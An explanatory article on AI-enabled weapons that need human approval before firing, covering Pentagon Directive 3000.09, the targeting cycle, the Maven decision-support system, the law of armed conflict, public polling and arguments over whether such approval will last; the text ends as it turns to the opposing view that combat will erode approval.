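# AI-enabled weapons that need human approval before they fire, and how they are expected to develop

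## What human approval means and where it falls in an attack

Many armed forces now use software to help find targets. Some of it searches drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals for objects that look like tanks, launchers or command posts, ranks what it finds and suggests a weapon for each. Other software, inside the weapon itself, recognises a target or keeps a missile pointed at one. Human approval before engagement means that a person must authorise each attack before a weapon is released. Officials and journalists usually call this a "human in the loop".

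Human approval differs from human supervision, or "human on the loop", in which the system attacks on its own unless a person stops it. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and engages targets without further human action. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that the operator may not know precisely what such a weapon will hit, or when and where. A supervised weapon is also an autonomous weapon, but one that a person can stop.

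Two kinds of system work under human approval, and a single attack can involve both. Decision-support systems gather data and propose targets, priorities or weapons, but do not fire. A commander who accepts a proposal may carry out the attack with an ordinary artillery shell. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the United States. The second kind is a weapon that recognises or tracks a target and then waits for authorisation, such as a drone whose camera software marks a vehicle but which attacks only if its operator approves. Someone approving a Maven proposal is often far from the target and judges a case that other people and programs have put together, while the drone operator judges what one camera shows at that moment.

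### The trouble with "the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. M. J. Pedelty, who reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA in 1965, sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. This distinction worked for simple machines, but DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* that it no longer works, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. The same driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity arises with the uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing, for which a pilot in another jet would, in a former Air Force Secretary's phrase, be "calling plays". One could place that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former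 secretary general of NATO, considers a human who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person does. His example is C-RAM, an Army gun system that detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and fires hundreds of 20-millimetre shells at them. An operator certifies the target, so the gun nominally has a human in the loop. But there is very little time to do this, and a former operator described the job as pressing a button, near the limit of how fast people can react.

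It is more useful to ask exactly what the person has authorised. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, usually called Directive 3000.09, takes this approach and distinguishes weapons by whether an operator must select the target. It defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement. An autonomous weapon system can do this without an operator, whereas a semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

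A weapon counts as semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to select. Its software may still search for possible targets, track and identify them, point them out to the operator, put the chosen ones in order, time the shot and steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance). The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch, so the operator may never see what the seeker has locked on to. The Pentagon relies instead on tactics and procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view when it switches on. Weapons of this sort are not new. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes munitions that complete the attack sequence by themselves once a human has fired them, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens semi-autonomous weapons to today's precision-guided ones. Horowitz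 also points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a looser standard.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, contends that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and would update the Pentagon's terms without replacing them. A bill before the U.S. Congress keeps the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons almost word for word, but changes "selected by an operator" to "previously selected by a human operator".

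### Four things a person may approve

"A person approved this strike" and "a person could have stopped it" are far apart, and quite different acts lie between them. Sorted by what the person authorises, they make a scale:

1. Single-target approval. The person authorises an attack on this vehicle, in this place.
2. Group approval. The person authorises attacks on a discrete set of targets, and the weapons may divide the set among themselves. The Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, a particular formation of tanks and a particular flotilla.
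3. Class approval. The person authorises attacks on a kind of target within an area and a time: any air-defence radar of a given type, say, inside a marked square for the next two hours. Nobody has looked at the individual radars.
4. Veto only. The person authorises no particular attack. The system selects and engages, and the person may stop it.

In the strict sense, human approval before engagement means that a person approves a single target or a specific group of targets. The Pentagon draws the same line. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, "does not constitute a specific target group". A weapon sent to hunt for that model is therefore an autonomous weapon, however carefully the commander chose the model, the search area and the hours.

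When targets move, an attack approved against a specific group can become an attack on a class of target within a small area. Suppose an officer approves an attack on ten tanks that a drone filmed together an hour earlier. By the time the weapons arrive, two of the tanks have left and three others of the same model have driven up. A seeker that identifies tanks by model cannot distinguish the new ones from those that were filmed.

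American policy limits class approval. The weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intended; if it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from the operator. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original policy in 2012, reads this as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The clause gives no figure for either limit, so it does not specify whether an approval may cover one square kilometre for ten minutes or a province for a week.

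The veto suits air and missile defence, where targets may arrive faster than anyone can approve them one by one. The Pentagon does not require its special senior review for supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, so long as they select only equipment, not people, as targets. One weapon may also appear at several points on the scale. Scharre mentions the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, air-defence systems with several modes that differ in autonomy. A crew might approve each shot when attacks are light and only watch when they are heavy, so whether such a system has human approval depends on the mode in use.

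Whether a veto should rank below class approval is debatable, because the scale measures how much a person has actively decided before the weapon strikes, not how safe the arrangement is. A commander who approves a class of targets makes a substantive decision in advance but may be unable to recall the weapon. An operator with a veto can still spare a wrongly chosen target if there is time to notice the mistake.

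### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the procedure a force follows to get from a possible target to an attack, and then to check the results. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) describes the American version in detail. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026 to incorporate a newer edition of the joint text, with fifty revised definitions and new requirements on reducing civilian harm. The Air Force's summary mentions no change in where approval falls in the cycle.

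For targets that stay put, the cycle is slow and works through lists. The commander of the operation sets objectives and decides who may validate targets and who may approve the target list. Intelligence staff study the enemy's forces as systems, such as an air-defence network with its radars, missile sites and command posts, and open an electronic folder on each object that looks worth attacking. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate, but their assessment does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every candidate because that would use up the capacity needed for objects that staff could easily misread or that civilians also use. A validation board checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such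 as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war.

Validated targets go into a ranked list. Planners match weapons to them and estimate the effects, and the commander approves the list, rejects it or changes it. Carelessness early in this process can be costly. FAS, in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, drew attention to a Pentagon manual of 2016 whose drafters warned, in bold type, that poor target development can do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists.)

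Many targets turn up too late for lists. For these the Joint Chiefs prescribe dynamic targeting, a sequence of six steps, and software can now take part in each of them:

| Step | What happens | What software can do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up a possible target | Marks objects in video and satellite pictures | Whether the detection deserves a closer look |
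| Fix | Staff confirm what it is and exactly where, and estimate how long it will stay | Brings different sensors together on one map | Whether the identification is good enough |
| Track | Sensors keep the target in view | Follows the object and updates its position | Which sensors to commit |
| Target | Staff validate the target, check restrictions, choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm | Ranks the available weapons | Whether to attack |
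| Engage | The order goes out and a crew releases the weapon | Steers some weapons to the target | Whether to break off |
| Assess | Sensors look at the result | Shows the effects on the same map | Whether to strike again |

The formal approval comes out of the step confusingly named "target", but other people have already influenced it by then. An analyst who accepts a label during the fix step determines much of what the commander is later told. The crew must identify the target again before firing and keep watching for changes that would require them to call off the attack.

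According to the journalist Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), AI is speeding up the find and fix steps, which come before anyone authorises a strike. The Joint Chiefs had already noted that the target step can take a long time because staff have so many requirements to satisfy. If detections arrive faster but the checks do not, more targets will be waiting for approval. Under the doctrine, when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". That sentence dates from 2018, so the pressure to shorten approval is older than the current software.

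### How Maven turns a picture into a proposal

Maven is the best-documented decision-support system for targeting, largely because of *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that draws on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards. US commands around the world and NATO allies now use Maven. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, the US and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026.

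Maven's first job is to bring data together on a single map. The version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown a good deal since. Drone video, ground radar, satellite radar images, signals intelligence and written documents come in incompatible formats, and analysts used to carry findings from one terminal to another, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

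The next step is image recognition. A computer-vision model has been trained on many labelled pictures to link visual patterns to kinds of object. When part of a live feed matches one of these patterns, the model draws a yellow box around the object and labels it. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the labels, which they can do in the same interface. In the Joint Chiefs' terms, a boxed object is at most an "emerging target", a detection that merits evaluation, and it becomes a nomination only when staff take it further.

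In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user selects a detection and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons in the area. It compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensor feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

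The person who approves the strike therefore sees a map of friendly forces and civilian populations, a marked object and a ranked list of ways to hit it. CSIS does not say whether the screen shows a confidence score for the model's label, or where the forecast of civilian harm appears relative to the ranking. Both would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to strike a target next to a home. The account of the demonstrations also leaves out the validation and the no-strike list check that the Joint Chiefs require before an order goes out.

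The system has since gained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which let users question it in ordinary language. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. So the reviewer may now receive a recommendation with reasons, where an earlier reviewer received a box. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Matthew Fecteau, a US Army lieutenant colonel who works with AI, sees a risk that people will increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it.

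The reported gains in speed are large but thinly sourced. GZERO Media, citing Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS reports a fivefold gain from language models on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, but its source is an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two accounts are not independent. The staffing comparison is more concrete. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, whereas that cell drew on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and headcount and includes no error rates.

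### The law an approver applies, and who the approver is

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, puts three duties on whoever decides to attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

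These duties call for different kinds of judgement. Image recognition can help determine whether an object is a rocket launcher, since that depends partly on what it looks like. Judging proportionality means comparing the expected deaths of people in a building with the expected military value of destroying something outside it. The two have no common unit, and the law does not specify how to weigh one against the other. Anews reports that before the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, the UN human rights office raised doubts about whether machines can make such assessments.

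American staff inform the judgement with a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm an attack will do to civilians and civilian objects. Trained and certified personnel normally make it while planners match weapons to the target. They produce a separate estimate for every weapon under consideration, because a large bomb and a small missile on the same spot endanger different numbers of people. The Joint Chiefs insist that neither a numerical process nor a casualty estimate may be the sole basis for deciding whether to strike.

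The estimate helps determine who decides. Each regional command has criteria for sensitive targets, and if staff expect the collateral damage to exceed them, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise, it is made by whoever the commander has authorised. A high estimate therefore sends the decision to someone more senior, which usually takes longer, but does not forbid the attack. Because the estimate depends on the weapon, software that ranks weapons can affect who approves the attack. If the top-ranked option carries a small warhead, the decision may stay with an officer on the scene.

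The Joint Chiefs caution that the method's estimates hold for particular conditions and that fairly small changes in how a force attacks can make them wrong. The estimates also cover only what happens if the weapon hits the intended object, so they are little help when the staff have misidentified that object, and better modelling cannot fix this.

### A vehicle beside a block of flats

In an invented example, a drone over a town films a truck next to a six-storey block of flats at seven in the evening. An AI model draws a box around the truck and labels it "rocket launcher". An analyst sees a long bed under a tarpaulin, which could also be a crane truck. Her map shows that a radio intercept placed a launcher unit in the district an hour ago, and a second drone, filming from a lower angle, shows the ends of tubes. She accepts the label. She guesses the crew will drive off within forty minutes,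 and a drone stays overhead to follow the truck if they do.

The case now reaches the target step. Staff check the no-strike list, which has a clinic two streets away. The flats are not on it, but the law still protects them because they are homes. Maven ranks two options by time to strike: a jet with a 500-pound bomb, nine minutes away, and a drone with a small missile, twenty-five minutes away. The drone is slower, but its estimated harm to civilians is lower. The bomb would probably bring down part of the building while most families are at home. That exceeds the command's criteria, so only the Secretary of Defense or the President could approve it. The missile would break windows and endanger anyone on the pavement, and the commander on duty may decide herself whether to approve it.

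She has to be satisfied that the truck is a launcher. It fired on a base that morning, and she must weigh the advantage of destroying it against the risk to people in the street, and ask whether waiting would spare them. The truck will have to leave by an open road, where a strike would endanger hardly anyone, but it might also disappear among the buildings. She approves the missile on condition that the pavement is clear. Twenty-five minutes later the drone's operator checks the picture again, sees two people come out of the front door and stop beside the cab, and holds fire.

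The attack described so far had single-target approval. With group approval, the commander might have authorised an attack on three launchers that a drone had filmed together in a field that afternoon. If one had since parked beside the flats, her estimate would still be for the field unless somebody looked again. With class approval, she would have authorised attacks on any launcher of that type within a ten-kilometre square until midnight, and her estimate could only be an average over all the places where such a truck might stop. An operator with only a veto would see the picture and have a few seconds to press a button to stop the attack, so the families' safety would depend on whether he noticed the building in time.

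## The view that approval will last and will speed adoption

The families beside the truck were spared because an operator had to look at the picture again before firing. Many officers and officials expect armed forces to keep requiring human approval. They predict that over the next few years, software will propose most AI-enabled attacks near civilians and a person will approve each one. They also predict that armed forces will bring these systems into combat sooner and more widely because a person approves each attack than they would if the systems attacked on their own.

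One half of this view could be true without the other. Approval might last only because politicians insist on it, and slow adoption. Or it might speed adoption and then disappear once commanders trust the systems. The claim that approval will last would be wrong if, by the end of the decade, armed forces were routinely sending weapons into towns to choose their own targets. The claim that it speeds adoption is harder to check, because nobody can compare the same war with and without approval.

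### Who holds it

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran, stated this view most firmly in a video on 11 March 2026. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said, adding that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. His forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in May that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) quotes this claim to criticize it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, promised a network of AI agents that would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished.

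Serving and former soldiers give reasons for keeping human approval. Fecteau holds that people remain in the loop because targeting is a command process, and a machine cannot take on a commander's responsibility. Drawing on his time leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that software may inform lethal decisions in ground combat but should never make them. Among researchers, CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, comes closest to the view that human approval will speed adoption. It argues that decision-support systems can make military planning faster and less labour-intensive while maintaining human judgement, and it wants the armed forces to adopt more of them.

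The official assurances are weaker evidence than they sound, because most of them describe present practice and they come from people who were defending a war. In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine, obtained by Bloomberg, that envisages a move from people initiating actions to human supervision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that guidance with deadlines followed exactly two months later. All of this is compatible with a forecast limited to the next few years and to attacks near civilians, but it makes Cooper's "always" hard to believe.

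Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but he told a conference that people must first be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). On that reasoning, human approval will last until people have that confidence, which may well take several years.

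### A commander who stays answerable

Military law is built around people who give and carry out orders. When a strike goes wrong, investigators ask who authorised it, what that person knew and whether the decision was reasonable given that information. If someone has approved each attack, existing procedures for investigation and discipline can start with a named officer, and lawyers don't need a new theory of who is responsible for what software does. Fecteau cites the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, which gives commanders final authority over targeting and how much risk to accept. The April doctrine likewise makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area, whatever automated tool they use.

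Legal scholars worry that weapons that fire without human approval could create a "responsibility gap". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, summarise the concern that when harm results from an opaque mixture of people and machines, it may be hard to identify anyone who can be held to account. An officer asked to bring such a weapon into a town and the lawyer advising her both have reason to hesitate.

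Still, accountability depends less on approval than its defenders suggest. American policy already requires anyone who authorises the use of an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The officer who launches one is accountable for the launch. Approval also makes someone accountable for the particular target, which matters most when the launch was reasonable but the target was wrong.

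### The review that semi-autonomous weapons avoid

The clearest administrative advantage of keeping human approval comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

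At the first review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement, that the weapon can keep to the intended time and area, and that its target selection accounts for risks to everything that is not a target. Plans for testing are enough at that stage. At the second review, they need test results from realistic conditions, including countermeasures an enemy might use. They also need proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon that has passed must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially.

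Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, and that select only equipment as targets.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only equipment.
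4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Under the proviso in the first exemption, a drone with two settings, one that waits for approval and one that does not, needs the senior review even if every crew leaves the second setting off. To avoid that review, the company has to leave the second setting out, and if it adds the setting later, the modified drone must go through the review. Commanders also need the senior officials' approval before modifying a weapon in the field to get around this rule. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to build human approval into the weapon, which supports both the prediction that approval will last and the prediction that it will speed adoption.

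Decision-support software may be even easier to adopt. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program like Maven, which does not fire weapons, appears to need neither the review nor an exemption from it.

The exemption spares developers two rounds of consent from very senior officials and the work of assembling a case for them. Semi-autonomous weapons still need rigorous testing, a legal review, trained operators and controls that those operators can readily understand. The office responsible should also document why each weapon qualifies.

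The amount of time that saves is not publicly known. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the review in the 2012 version of the directive "incredibly rigorous". But Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and when campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, the official would not discuss individual systems. Developers may have kept an operator in charge of target selection to avoid the review, or they may have had few autonomous weapons ready to submit. The available evidence is consistent with both explanations, and only the first would show that the exemption changes what companies build.

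Autonomous weapons can also pass the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that American policy does not prohibit them. According to a separate note by the Congressional Research Service (2026), the human judgement that the policy requires can consist of assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, but the January 2023 text is still the latest known version. If a new version makes the review quicker for autonomous weapons, the review will be a weaker reason to prefer weapons that need approval.

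### Procedures that already exist

A force that adopts AI-enabled weapons that need human approval can keep most of its existing rules. In the targeting cycle, someone already validates the target and someone decides whether to attack, and the rules of engagement specify who. Software that finds objects or ranks weapons takes over staff work before and after these steps. The staff have to learn the new software, but the commander's authority doesn't change.

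An autonomous weapon would also need someone to translate the rules of engagement into limits a machine can apply, such as an area, a time window, a list of target types and conditions for breaking off. With such a weapon, the staff could not estimate civilian harm for a single address.

This mechanism is plausible, but CSET's own research suggests that it is not the main influence on the pace of adoption. Its researchers studied two processes that could use decision-support software, resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning daily air missions on a 72-hour timeline. In both, the chief obstacle was getting the data, a problem that human approval neither causes nor solves. Individual units held much of the data in slides or in spreadsheets that no other unit used.

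The claim of "little change" may also hold only at first. A force may adopt a system because it fits the existing procedure, then find that the procedure is too slow for the system. CSET sees a chance to revisit the decades-old 72-hour timeline once software can do the planning faster, and the Pentagon has already added a chapter on AI to its targeting doctrine.

### What the public and allies accept

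The polling firm Morning Consult asked Americans directly about human approval in two polls. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), commissioned by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, covered 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its models. *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covered 2,200 adults from 6 to 8 March. Both polls had a margin of error of two percentage points.

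| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Whether a human being "should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force" | 79% said yes, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans |
| ITIF | Whether AI is still too unreliable to make life-or-death decisions in war unless people oversee it | 75% said yes |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Support for "requiring that a human operator must approve the use of lethal force" before an AI-powered military system can take a life | 53% strongly and 20% somewhat in favour; 12% against; 15% not sure |
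| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Whether AI weapons should ever be free to "decide on their own" to kill in war, with the final decision not left to a person | 29% agreed; 57% disagreed; 14% not sure |

The wording of the second poll probably increased support for requiring approval. Its first item invited people to agree that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment", and if respondents saw the items in that order, they had already endorsed the principle before the question on approval. Even so, 29 per cent accepted machines that decide on their own, more than the 12 per cent who opposed a requirement for approval, so some people must have given answers that are hard to reconcile.

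In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for Jungherr and colleagues in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six uses of military AI, which combined lethal or non-lethal purposes with three degrees of automation: advice to a person, action with a human in the loop, and full autonomy. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Otherwise, people made little distinction between the uses. This suggests that anyone who wants to field a lethal system can avoid most of the additional unease about autonomous killing by keeping a person in the decision.

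The claim that public acceptance speeds adoption goes further than these polls do. None of them asked whether human approval would make people accept a particular weapon, and in the ITIF poll only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy "AI-controlled weapons" at all. Few people are paying attention, since just 8 per cent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the use of AI in the Iran war, according to a survey that Mother Jones reports. Opinion can also change. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 per cent were in favour, but people changed their minds when told to suppose that another country was working on them. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons is still 74 per cent, down from 81 per cent in 2024, according to a survey by CISSM, a research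 centre at the University of Maryland. The polls show little public resistance to weapons that need human approval, but they do not show that a government would suffer much for dropping that requirement.

The evidence on allies is mixed. NATO members already use Maven, and shared software is easier to accept if each country's own officers approve its strikes. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. One British official argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". If allies relax their own rules, human approval will do less to persuade them to adopt these systems.

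### Fielding a system before anyone would trust it alone

Approval lowers the standard that software must meet to be useful. In a hypothetical case, a program proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and the command will accept at most 2 wrong strikes in 100. Without review, 5 per cent of the strikes would be wrong, which is too many. If a reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 wrong proposals and, by mistake, 50 of the 950 right ones, 910 strikes remain. Of these, 10 are wrong, or about 1 per cent, which is within the command's limit.

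Whether the software should be deployed depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If she catches only 10 of the 50 errors, then 40 of the 940 strikes are wrong, which is more than 4 per cent, and the software should not have been deployed. Experiments on automation bias offer evidence about how many errors a reviewer is likely to catch.

Developers and customers seem to reason this way. Anthropic supplied AI tools that the Pentagon used in its Iran operations, while insisting that the technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Mother Jones repeats a report that the company's model was right about targets about 60 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad weather, and links this to the Pentagon's promise of a human in the loop. The figures are second-hand and the test is not described, so they are weak evidence of the system's accuracy. But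 if the error rates are anything like these, a commander might still want the weapon to suggest targets, though nobody would let it choose them by itself.

Once the system is in service, each label that an analyst accepts or corrects can help engineers learn where the model fails and officers learn when to distrust it. CSET recommends using decision-support tools in command centres during real operations for roughly this reason, so that users gain experience and developers hear what went wrong. This evidence could eventually provide the confidence that Bradley asks for.

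The record would have a serious gap, though. If a reviewer rejects a proposed target and nobody attacks it, the force may never find out whether the target was real. If she accepts one, the later assessment may show that a building collapsed but not who was in it. A high acceptance rate therefore measures how often reviewers agreed with the software, not how often the software was right. The same record that speeds adoption could also shorten the life of approval, because someone arguing that the reviewer is no longer needed would cite its long run of apparent success.

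### Why civilians nearby strengthen the case

Ramos concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He objects to using them in streets, where a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure in an upstairs window may be hanging out washing or about to shoot. Soldiers infer intent from context, while the enemy tries to mislead them. A classifier works only from the image, which often lacks the information needed to tell these cases apart.

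Proportionality makes this problem worse, because identifying the truck beside the flats, even perfectly, does not show how many people are at home, how much the launcher matters to the battle, or whether it will be on an empty road in an hour.

The stakes also change when civilians are close. Let *p* be the chance that a review stops a wrong strike, *L* the harm that strike would have done, *q* the chance that a genuine target escapes during the review, and *V* the value of hitting it. As a rough rule, the review is worth its delay when *pL* is greater than *qV*. Next to a block of flats *L* is very large, and *p* is probably higher too because the scene is confusing. Over the open sea both may be small. With a missile seconds from a ship, *q* is close to one and *V* is the ship. This is why someone can believe firmly in approval for towns and see no use for it in missile defence. (The law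 is stricter than the formula. If a further check is feasible, the attacker owes it to the civilians, even where the sums come out the other way.)

Ramos's own experience is awkward for his argument. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, he had radio intercepts, reports from his snipers and confirmation from a machine-gun team. Because they all agreed, he authorised his men to fire at what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, so accountability worked even though his judgement had failed. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have helped him. It might equally have combined the three mistaken reports into a single marker on a map, labelled as high confidence.

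### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure in favour of systems that need human approval is the 18th Airborne Corps's staffing comparison of about 20 people with Maven to about 2,000 in 2003. CSET treats this as the benchmark for other military processes to match, citing its own 2024 paper as the source.

The 20 people in this result include those who review and decide, so the corps removed about 99 per cent of the posts and still kept human approval. If that is right, removing the approvers as well could save only a few more people, which gives a force short of staff little reason to do so. Advocates of autonomy therefore need an argument based on speed or jammed radio links rather than staff savings.

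The comparison also lacks error rates, an estimate of civilian harm and a figure for how long each approval took. The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the 2003 cell was fighting a war, with real civilians in the area and an enemy trying to deceive it. Drones, networks and digital maps also improved over the twenty years between the two, so Maven cannot account for the whole difference. Because the corps did not try a version without approval, the exercises show that it could get this result while requiring approval, but not that approval helped.

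### Easier to adopt is not the same as safer to use

All the mechanisms described so far explain why armed forces would accept a system, but only the reviewer's ability to catch errors makes the system safer. The others work even if the reviewer catches none. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review whether or not its operator ever rejects a target, and a minister can assure parliament that humans decide even if they take only four seconds. Human approval could therefore make a doubtful system seem acceptable and get it into service when an honest assessment would have kept it out.

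Carrying out more strikes can also increase the total number of mistakes, even if each strike is less likely to be wrong. Suppose staff working by hand would have carried out 100 attacks, 2 of them wrong. The hypothetical program with the good reviewer carried out 910, 10 of them wrong. It made five times as many mistakes, even though its error rate was about half as high.

The strike on an elementary school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, illustrates the objection. It killed an estimated 120 children, according to Bloomberg; Mother Jones reports more than 150 deaths, most of them young children. Fecteau thinks outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and says people had validated the target using satellite imagery and intelligence reviews. Mother Jones argues that the involvement of a human "does not lessen the harm done", and criticizes most proposed safeguards for covering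 fully autonomous weapons but not the semi-autonomous systems already in use.

In defence of approval, Fecteau argues that the failure at Minab was in the data, so removing either the AI or the human would not have prevented it. A fair comparison would also include the older method, in which overworked staff, working without software, missed targets and used outdated files. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could make such errors rarer, for instance by automatically checking proposed targets against public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Such a check should find a school that appears on a public map.

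The reply is right that a wrong strike by a system requiring human approval does not by itself discredit the requirement, but it is less convincing as a defence of fast adoption. An automatic warning helps only if the person who receives it has time to investigate and the authority to stop the attack. A commander can use the hours that software saves for either more checks or more targets. Cooper's figure of 5,500 targets in under two weeks shows that American forces got many more targets, but not whether anyone examined each one for longer.

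## The view that combat will push approval aside

People who expect approval to fade accept that a person approves most strikes today. But they doubt that many commanders facing an enemy who can hit back hard will use the time that software saves for extra checks. They predict that, under pressure, armed forces will move from approving each target to approving classes of targets, and then to keeping only a veto.

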